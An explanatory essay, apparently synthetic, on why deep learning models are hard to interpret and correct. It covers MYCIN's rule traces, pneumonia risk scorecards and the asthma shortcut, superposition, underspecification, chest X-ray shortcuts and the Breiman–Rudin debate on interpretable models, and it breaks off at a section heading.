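# Why deep learning models lose explainability, and how domain experts can correct them and trace the effect

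## What did experts understand and control before deep learning?

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to let people understand, check and correct the predictions of computer models. Most of this work now concerns deep learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a large network until the network's outputs match recorded examples. A deep learning model for chest X-rays is trained on images and diagnoses, without a radiologist's description of pneumonia, and the training produces whatever internal patterns help to predict the diagnosis. Such models are flexible because nobody has to write the knowledge down, but a radiologist has very little to examine when a prediction looks wrong.

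Domain experts, such as clinicians or fraud analysts, are best placed to notice a wrong prediction because they know its subject, even if they know no machine learning. Before deep learning, they had a good deal of control over the models in their fields. They supplied a program's rules, or they chose the inputs of a statistical formula and read the number it attached to each one. Both kinds of model are interpretable, meaning a person can follow the model's own computation from input to output. Neither gave experts everything they might want, and what was missing is easier to see in these small systems than in a deep network.

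### MYCIN and the rule trace

In the 1970s, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, a program to help physicians identify the bacteria behind blood infections and meningitis and choose antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, then it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. The certainty factor measures how strongly the conclusion holds if both conditions are definitely true.

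Getting such rules from physicians took some work. The MYCIN developers recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that asking their medical collaborators for everything they knew was useless. The developers instead discussed difficult patients with them, pressed them to justify each question or decision, and collected the knowledge in small pieces.

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, its main developer, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the group realised an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the resulting explanation facility. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It looked up the rules that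 could settle the goal, turned each missing fact in their conditions into a new goal, and asked the physician a question when necessary. As it worked, it stored a tree of goals, listing under each goal the rules it had tried and why any had failed.

When MYCIN displayed a question, such as whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN printed Rule 037 and marked the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moved up one goal and printed Rule 003, which used the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW went in the other direction and showed where a finding came from. The oxygen finding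 came from Rule 027, and the staining result came from the physician's answer to question 11.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, whether or not it sounds plausible. MYCIN's traces were faithful almost by construction, because the program recorded the order in which it executed its rules, then translated those same rules in that order.

An explanation could faithfully reproduce the rules MYCIN used and still leave out the reasons for them. Clancey's 1983 article *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes his attempt to teach medical students from those rules. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. It doesn't mention that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, so a student who asked for the reason could get only the rule again. MYCIN also established that a patient had meningitis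 before considering whether it was bacterial, simply because whoever wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. It tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them. Some of the missing reasons may never have been available to write down, since Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct.

An expert could find a bad rule and change it, but Clancey notes that some rules existed mostly to control when other rules ran. A small edit to one rule could therefore change parts of a consultation that the expert had not considered, even though the edit itself was visible in the rule's text.

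### Regressions and scorecards

A statistical formula is easier to edit because its parts are added together. In a regression, an expert picks the inputs and a fitting procedure gives each one a weight, which is how much that input raises or lowers the prediction. A scorecard replaces the weights with whole-number points that a person can add up by hand.

The Pneumonia Severity Index is a well-known scorecard that hospitals still use to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death within 30 days. Fine, Auble, Yealy and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, used records of 14,199 adult inpatients to derive points for age, coexisting disease, abnormal physical findings (such as 30 or more breaths a minute) and abnormal laboratory results. The total places a patient in one of five risk classes. They then checked the scorecard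 on 38,039 other inpatients and on a separate group of 2,287 patients, where seven of the 1,575 people in the three lowest classes died. Working out the score by hand takes several minutes, as *Improving Discrimination in Predicting Level of Care Needed for Patients* points out.

MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* prints a version of the scorecard that adds 10 points for low blood oxygen and 20 for low sodium. Its advice changes from treatment at home to admission when the total exceeds 90. According to a footnote, many clinicians consider low oxygen an absolute reason to admit. They can disagree with the scorecard on this specific point because they can see how many points it assigns to low oxygen.

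### The asthma example

The best-known case of a clinician's knowledge conflicting with a learned pattern also comes from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, building each model on data from 9,847 patients and testing it on 4,352 others. For the project's logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, medical experts had divided every continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age.

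The project also tried a program that derived rules from data. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied this approach to hospital admission in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*. One rule the program produced was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that they also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide on admission would send home people whose survival had depended on intensive care. Caruana and colleagues present this explanation of the lower death rate as clinical knowledge and do not measure it. The records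 could hardly test it, since nobody may withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die, so the clinician is adding knowledge that the data do not contain.

The project's logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, and there the repair was to change one weight from negative to zero or to a positive number. (Two decades later Caruana and colleagues found and edited it again in an additive model, which has a separate curve for each input.) A small constructed model, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic:

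log-odds of death = −3.0 + 1.0 (over 65) − 0.7 (asthma) + 1.5 (low oxygen)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies to the patient and 0 if it does not. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of *z* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−z). A patient with all three features has log-odds of −1.2, which is a risk of 23%. If a clinician sets the asthma weight to zero, the log-odds rise to −0.5 and the risk to 38%.

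| Constructed patient | Risk before the edit | Risk after the edit | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma only | 2.4% | 4.7% | +2.3 |
| Asthma, over 65 | 6.3% | 11.9% | +5.6 |
| Asthma, over 65, low oxygen | 23.1% | 37.8% | +14.6 |
| Over 65, low oxygen, no asthma | 37.8% | 37.8% | 0 |

The last column shows the traced effect of the clinician's edit, which is the difference between the prediction made with an expert's contribution and the prediction made without it. For every patient with asthma, the effect is 0.7 on the log-odds scale. In percentage points it varies with the patient's other risks, so a report of a traced effect has to name the scale. For patients without asthma, the effect is zero on either scale. The edit is visible as one changed number, and subtraction gives its exact effect.

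The two models in the table differ in a single weight. A statistician could instead delete asthma from the inputs and refit the whole formula, but Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining terms can then change, because inputs are correlated. Wheezing or chronic lung disease, both of which are in the pneumonia data, might absorb part of the asthma pattern, which would also change the predictions for some patients without asthma.

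A weight of zero is also a judgement, because it gives a patient with asthma the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without it. Caruana and colleagues hold that asthma patients outside hospital are at much higher risk. A clinician who agreed might choose +0.3, which would put the patient with all three features at 45%, but the historical records can't be used to check that number.

### How a neural network learns

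A neural network starts from the same weighted sum. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. A layer is a set of units that take the same inputs. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and a deep network has many layers. The constructed model above amounts to a network with one output unit and no layers between it and the inputs.

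Training is the search for good weights. A program starts with arbitrary weights and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the actual outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

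This procedure produces the asthma pattern. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 100 patients in the training data have all three features, and that 23 of them died. The asthma weight starts at zero, and the other weights are held fixed. At first, the model predicts a risk of 38% for each patient. With this loss, the gradient entry for the asthma weight is the average predicted risk minus the observed death rate, 0.38 − 0.23 = 0.15. The entry is positive, so the program keeps lowering the weight until the prediction reaches 23%, at a weight of about −0.7. The average loss per patient drops from 0.59 to 0.54. The calculation doesn't include the reason the other 77 patients survived.

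If someone resumed training on the same records without holding the corrected weight fixed, the gradient would push it back towards −0.7. The corrected model would also be less accurate than the original on further records from the same hospitals, because asthma patients there did die less often.

A network with middle layers has no single weight for asthma. The pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues have 46 inputs, so even one middle layer of ten units would have 460 weights from the inputs, ten of them for asthma. Setting all ten to zero would make the network ignore asthma. But none of the ten gives the effect of asthma on the risk, and that effect can differ from patient to patient.

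### Four separate demands

People who ask for an explainable model may want to do any of four things. Understanding a model means following how it gets from input to output. Auditing it means searching for faults, including ones nobody suspected. Correcting it means changing a particular behaviour without affecting the rest. Tracing a contribution means measuring its effect on a given prediction.

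The four are separate, though this is easy to overlook because the constructed asthma model satisfies all of them. MYCIN's users could follow its rules without learning why the rules were right. An engineer can trace the effect of a change to an opaque network without understanding the network, by running it before and after the change and subtracting one prediction from the other.

The pneumonia researchers knew how to correct a suspected flaw in their neural networks, but they could not audit the networks for others. The networks were their most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor), though on the other dataset the lead was only about 0.02. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma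 pattern too, inferring this from the rules because nobody had read it in the networks themselves. They could have retrained the networks without the asthma patients or deleted the asthma input, but they chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what else in the networks might need repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to learn that pregnancy lowers risk.

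The worry was reasonable, because the additive model of 2015 also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner of the 1990s project had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, Caruana explains in a talk abstract for AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, but he believes that the old networks had learned those patterns as well. Reading the rules was a fair audit of the rule learner, but it did not show what the networks had learned, even though they drew on the same kind of hospital records.

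## Why does a deep network stop being readable?

A deep network is hard to audit because its weights mean very little one at a time. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since a clinician could check even a thousand-line scorecard one line at a time, though it would be tedious. Secrecy doesn't explain it either, because the pneumonia researchers had built their networks themselves and could have printed every weight. A company that keeps its scorecard confidential creates a separate problem, which disclosure would solve. Constructed networks with only two or six weights are enough to show why individual weights mean so little.

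### Features that nobody named

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and uses. The pneumonia experts chose the features of their regression, down to the age ranges, whereas an X-ray network starts from pixels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) shrank each chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, before training. A radiologist can't say how any one pixel should affect the diagnosis, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next.

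DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a logistic regression as a simple model for comparison. Because a single pixel has no stable meaning, they passed each X-ray through a network trained on everyday photographs and fitted the regression to 1,024 values from its next-to-last layer instead of to the pixels. The regression had one weight for each value, but nobody had a name for what the values represented.

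Networks can work without named features even in fields with a lot of theory. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes an ensemble of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast four weather variables across the globe. The inputs were earlier values of the same variables and some information on terrain and sunlight. The researchers used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather, but the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading forecasting centre. A meteorologist can read such a network's inputs and outputs, but has no assurance that anything in between corresponds to a front or a pressure system.

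Some learned features are recognisable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions units in an image classifier that respond to curves. Its working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, which the paper admits is slightly circular. The definition doesn't require that people understand the feature, because a network that predicts protein structures might rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has described. Domain experts therefore can't assume that their terms match a network's features. A clinician who wants to ask how the network used "fluid in the lung" must first establish whether it computes anything of the kind.

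### No fixed weight for an input

Named inputs would not be enough to make a deep network readable, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Take the asthma model from the 1990s example and add a single middle unit, again with invented numbers:

log-odds of death = −3.0 + 1.0 (over 65) − 0.7 (asthma) + 1.5 (low oxygen) + 1.2 × max(0, asthma + low oxygen − 1)

The last term is zero unless the patient has both asthma and low oxygen, so asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.7 when oxygen is normal and raises them by 0.5 when it is low. A clinician who asks for the weight of asthma therefore has to specify the patient's oxygen level.

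A scorecard could include one such interaction as an extra line, but adding layers multiplies the number of interactions. In a network with three middle layers of ten units, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 routes from the asthma input to the output. Each route passes through four weights, and its contribution depends on their product. If a unit's total is negative, the unit outputs zero and closes every route through it, so the open routes differ from patient to patient. An analyst can add up the weight products along the open routes for a given patient to get the effect of a very small change in an input. That effect may not hold for another patient, or for a larger change in the same patient's input.

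### Features that share neurons

The units in a network's middle layers are often called neurons. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron values. This is called superposition, and because of it an analyst may not find one neuron per feature.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three X-ray findings: fluid, a pacemaker and a rib fracture. The two neuron values are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and each finding is an arrow of length 1 from the centre. With the arrows 120 degrees apart, their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which makes six weights. The next layer computes a reading for each finding by multiplying each neuron value by the matching coordinate of that finding's arrow and adding the results. If only fluid is present, its reading is 1, but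 the readings for the pacemaker and the fracture are each −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, instead of 0. A function that sets negative readings to zero removes both errors.

| Findings present | Raw readings (fluid, pacemaker, fracture) | After negative totals become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fluid and pacemaker | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

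When a patient has two findings, each reads at half strength, and a patient with all three looks the same as a patient with none. Whether this matters depends on how often findings occur together. If each occurs independently in 5% of patients, about 5% of the patients with any finding have more than one, and if each occurs in half of patients, 57% do.

An analyst cannot match either neuron to a single finding. The second neuron, for example, is positive for a pacemaker and negative for a fracture. Setting the first neuron to zero removes the fluid reading, but it also cuts the pacemaker and fracture readings to 0.75.

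Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial lists of features, each of which was zero with a set probability (its sparsity) and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a small network to compress each list into fewer neurons and then rebuild it, penalizing errors on important features more heavily. With five features, two neurons and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features for 5 neurons or 80 features for 20 neurons, also stored more features as sparsity rose.

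They explain the result by adapting a formula by Saxe and colleagues for networks that do not zero negative totals. If all features are equally important, the cost of an arrangement is roughly

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the arrow for feature i. The first sum is the cost of storing features weakly or not at all, and the second is the cost of overlap between them. The three arrows at 120 degrees have full length, so the first sum is zero, but the overlaps cost 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one finding and storing the other two at right angles costs only 1. Zeroing negative totals changes the comparison: when findings occur one at a time, the negative overlaps cost nothing, and storing all three is free.

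Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things, but the survey points out that this alone does not establish superposition as the cause. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that a network can end up with mixed neurons even when its performance doesn't require them. The toy results themselves look solid, since *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) exactly reproduces the case of two features in one neuron and statistically reproduces the larger pattern.

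The toy model's features are independent, but medical findings tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies networks that store which words occur in passages of internet text. Training can arrange words that often appear together so that their overlap strengthens the correct readings, whereas overlap is only noise in the standard account. If an X-ray network did the same with fluid and an enlarged heart, the reading for fluid would partly reflect the heart, and an analyst could mistake one for the other. Some features may also be missing. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of the toy model in which the network drops some features even though the ones it stores overlap. An expert's search for a rare finding may therefore fail because the network never stored it.

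Overlap also makes edits risky. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists interference between features as one reason researchers struggle to predict how an intervention will change a model's behaviour. Designers can reduce the overlap somewhat. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number of weights over more neurons and reports less interference and better performance. But *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) argues that a network with no interference would perform only as well as a linear one. Other researchers leave the network unchanged and try to separate the features afterwards, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

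### Many networks fit the same data

Even if an analyst managed to read one network, training it again on the same data could produce another that predicts equally well in a different way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source.

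Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they remain infectious. With invented values, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give growth of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts can't be used to tell the pairs apart, yet in the standard epidemic model the epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population with the first pair and about 51% with the second. Epidemiologists narrow the choice using other knowledge, such as how the virus behaves in patients.

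For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, then ran stress tests, which probe specific behaviours that ordinary testing doesn't check.

Fifty copies of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Thirty copies of a larger model trained on far more images were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied much more on some of the corrupted photographs than on the originals.

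The language experiment used five separately trained copies of BERT and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed in how strongly they linked occupations to gender. The correlation between a version's judgements and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the more accurate versions were only slightly more likely to have a strong link.

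In the medical case, 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The networks covered three designs with five seeds each, and their scores on ordinary test data were very similar. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They reasoned that these changes should barely affect a network relying on the patient's physiology, since the timing and choice of tests largely reflect how a hospital organises its work (though not entirely, because kidney function varies over the day). Performance fell by different amounts in different networks. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

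The evidence from medical images is more limited. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data, but that test had only 287 images. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier showed unusual variation for one skin type, a result D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory. But changing the seed covers only a small part of the range of models a training procedure could return, so the experiments probably understate the problem.

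An explanation or audit therefore applies to one trained network and may not hold after retraining. A published description of the training is not enough to identify that network. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave says that COVID-19 researchers usually share directions for building their models but not the trained models, and that the same directions can produce a range of models.

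When many networks perform equally well, people can also choose among them, and some researchers argue that the alternatives often include a simple model. D'Amour and colleagues found in a preliminary test that a kidney network trained without time stamps did as well on ordinary data as one trained with them. Experts could have excluded the time stamps without measurably hurting performance on that data, but nothing in the training procedure would have excluded them.

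### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold when the model is used. The asthma pattern was a shortcut, and clinicians recognised it because the model had an input called asthma. Shortcuts in images are harder to notice because nobody lists them as inputs.

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

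Most of the first score came from telling the hospitals apart. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at an X-ray, gives 0.861 on the combined set. Zech and colleagues also trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

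To test this explanation, they drew new training sets with equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, networks did better on new images from those two hospitals and worse at Indiana than a network trained on evenly divided cases. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The networks trained on a single hospital also did about as well at Indiana as at that hospital, so a shortcut of this kind does not always show up as lower accuracy elsewhere.

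COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. Many early ones took all positive images from one source and all negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical example with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models, including the logistic regression on 1,024 borrowed features, generalised no better.

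To find out what the networks were using, the researchers edited the images. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a negative and a positive image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks responded to markers and positioning, but not how large the effect was on average.

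Researchers usually check for shortcuts by testing a network on data from another hospital, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that this test can miss them. For example, a network could infer a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if men and women have different infection rates at both hospitals, the shortcut would work at both. High accuracy, even on outside data, therefore does not show that the network has learned to recognize the disease.

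Later work supports the concern, though it also suggests that careful data collection helps. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found so few clinically viable models, and notes that more data does not necessarily help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result does not rule out other shortcuts in those three datasets.

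A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. The second dataset ran almost a year later into the pandemic, so the patients or the disease may have changed.

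### Where an expert's label goes

A radiologist who notices a wrong prediction can add the correct label to the training data. In a regression with one input, the label would shift one weight. In a deep network it shifts many, by amounts that depend on one another. The smallest network with this property has one middle unit, which here passes its total on unchanged:

y = w₂ × w₁ × x

Let x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, so the output w₁w₂x is 1. An expert gives the correct output as 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error, 1 − 2 = −1, times the other weight, which is −0.5 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. One training step of size 0.1 moves w₁ to 2.05 and w₂ to 0.7, and the output rises to 1.435.

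A network with both weights at 1 would have given the same output as the original for every x, since 1 × 1 = 2 × 0.5, but the same label would have moved its output only to 1.21. Testing the two networks' predictions beforehand could not have shown that they would respond differently to the same correction.

Now suppose a second expert labels the same input, and training takes one more step. The last column gives the traced effect of the first label on the final output.

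| Second expert's label | Output with the first label | Output without it | Traced effect of the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.435 | 1.000 | +0.435 |
| 0 | 0.791 | 0.585 | +0.206 |
| 3 | 2.205 | 1.890 | +0.315 |

The first expert did the same thing in every row, but the effect on the final output depends on what the second expert did afterwards. In a model with a single weight, y = wx, starting from w = 1, the first label would add 0.09 to the final output whether the second label was 0 or 3. The middle unit causes this dependence, even though the two-weight network can compute only what the one-weight model can.

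After the labels 2 and 0, the weights are about 1.95 and 0.41. Other sequences of labels could have led to the same weights, so an analyst who has only the finished network cannot work out what the first expert contributed. To recover that contribution exactly, the analyst needs a record of the training and a second run without that expert's label.

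## Must accuracy be paid for with explainability?

If many different networks can fit the same hospital records equally well, a short scorecard might too. A hospital could then use the scorecard, which its clinicians can read, without losing accuracy. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2001 about how often such a simple model is as accurate as a complex one.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

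Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought models were rarely both accurate and easy to interpret. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) compared single decision trees with random forests on ten datasets. A decision tree sorts cases by asking one yes-or-no question after another. A random forest grows many trees, perhaps 100, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets, cutting the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% for handwritten or printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

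Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disagrees. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions in fields such as health care and criminal justice, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them later. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she replies directly to Breiman that his idea of a simple model was too narrow. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses questions by rules of thumb and may miss the best tree. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. His other simple model, the linear formula, must add the same amount of risk for every year of age, whereas a curve can level off.

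Breiman had heard a similar objection in 2001 from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. Hoadley found no addition that improved his scorecard's performance on test data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, partly because of her own work on manhole fires in New York. In that work, no complex method beat logistic regression, and the power engineers who saw the regressions helped her team find faults in the data.

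Each side picked its own examples, so these examples can't show how common the trade-off is. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) argues that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate, but that the trade-off appears in some situations.

### Why a simple model might exist

Breiman had also noticed that very different models often have nearly the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. With 30 possible inputs, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of the resulting models usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He saw this as a reason to distrust any one readable formula, since another might fit as well and make different inputs look important.

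Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the same effect to argue for readable models. If good models are plentiful, some of them are probably simple. They define the Rashomon set as every model *f* whose average loss on the training data is within a tolerance θ of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

Suppose θ is 0.05, a network's loss is 0.01 above the best, and a scorecard makes almost the same predictions as the network. If small changes in predictions cause only small changes in loss, the scorecard's loss might be 0.03 above the best. That is within the 0.05 limit, so the scorecard is in the Rashomon set too. A large Rashomon set can contain many networks that differ clearly from one another. If each has a simple model that makes almost the same predictions, the set also contains many simple models.

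The argument fails if small changes in predictions can make the loss jump. It also fails if the simple models are clustered far from the good complex ones, because then even a large Rashomon set may contain no simple models. Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for their accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. Real scorecards are not drawn at random, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

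Nobody can check the crucial condition directly, because it concerns performance on future cases. Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 tabular datasets, which have a row for each case and a column for each input. They ran five methods, from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated what fraction of all decision trees of a certain depth were good. The fraction was always tiny, but the five methods performed about equally well where it was relatively large, while their results were sometimes similar and sometimes very different where it was smaller. An analyst can therefore run several standard methods first and treat similar results as a sign that a simple model is worth looking for.

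In these experiments, a model counted as "good" if its error rate was at most five percentage points above the best. That is a generous standard. Breiman's tree and forest for breast cancer would count as about equally good under it, although the tree made twice as many errors.

Rudin attributes the abundance of good models to noise, the randomness in outcomes that remains even when the inputs are known. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. A complex model tends to fit this randomness in the training data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier datasets lead to larger shares of good models in this way.

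Breiman's results only partly fit this explanation. On his diabetes data, the forest got 24.2% of cases wrong and the single tree 25.3%, so the added complexity barely improved accuracy. But on data about types of glass, the forest got 22.0% wrong and the tree 30.4%, so a high error rate doesn't guarantee that a simple model will do as well.

### One curve for each input

The readable models that do best on tabular data are usually more flexible than a scorecard. A generalised additive model keeps the addition of a regression but replaces each weight with a curve:

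log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(oxygen) + f₃(asthma) + …

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that also includes terms for a few pairs of inputs. The training program divides each measurement into narrow ranges and starts from a constant risk for everyone. It fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only age, and adds a fraction of the result to the age curve. It does the same for oxygen, asthma and every other input, then repeats the cycle many times. Because the steps are small, no single input's curve captures all of a pattern that several inputs share. Finally, the program finds the few pairs of inputs that best account for the remaining errors and fits a table of values for each pair.

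To make a prediction, the EBM looks up one number on each curve and in each table and adds them. The list of these numbers is a faithful explanation. Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* that this explanation is exact, whereas the separate methods people use to interpret opaque models are often only approximate.

Asthma has only two possible values, so its curve is a single step. In the constructed pneumonia regression, the step would go from 0 without asthma to −0.7 with it, and a clinician could change the −0.7 to zero. If the EBM also had a table for asthma and low oxygen, the clinician would have to check that too. Suppose the table adds 1.2 when a patient has both, as the middle unit did in the constructed network. Changing only the step would then increase the effect of asthma at low oxygen from 0.5 to 1.2, which the clinician may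 not have intended.

### Editing the curves

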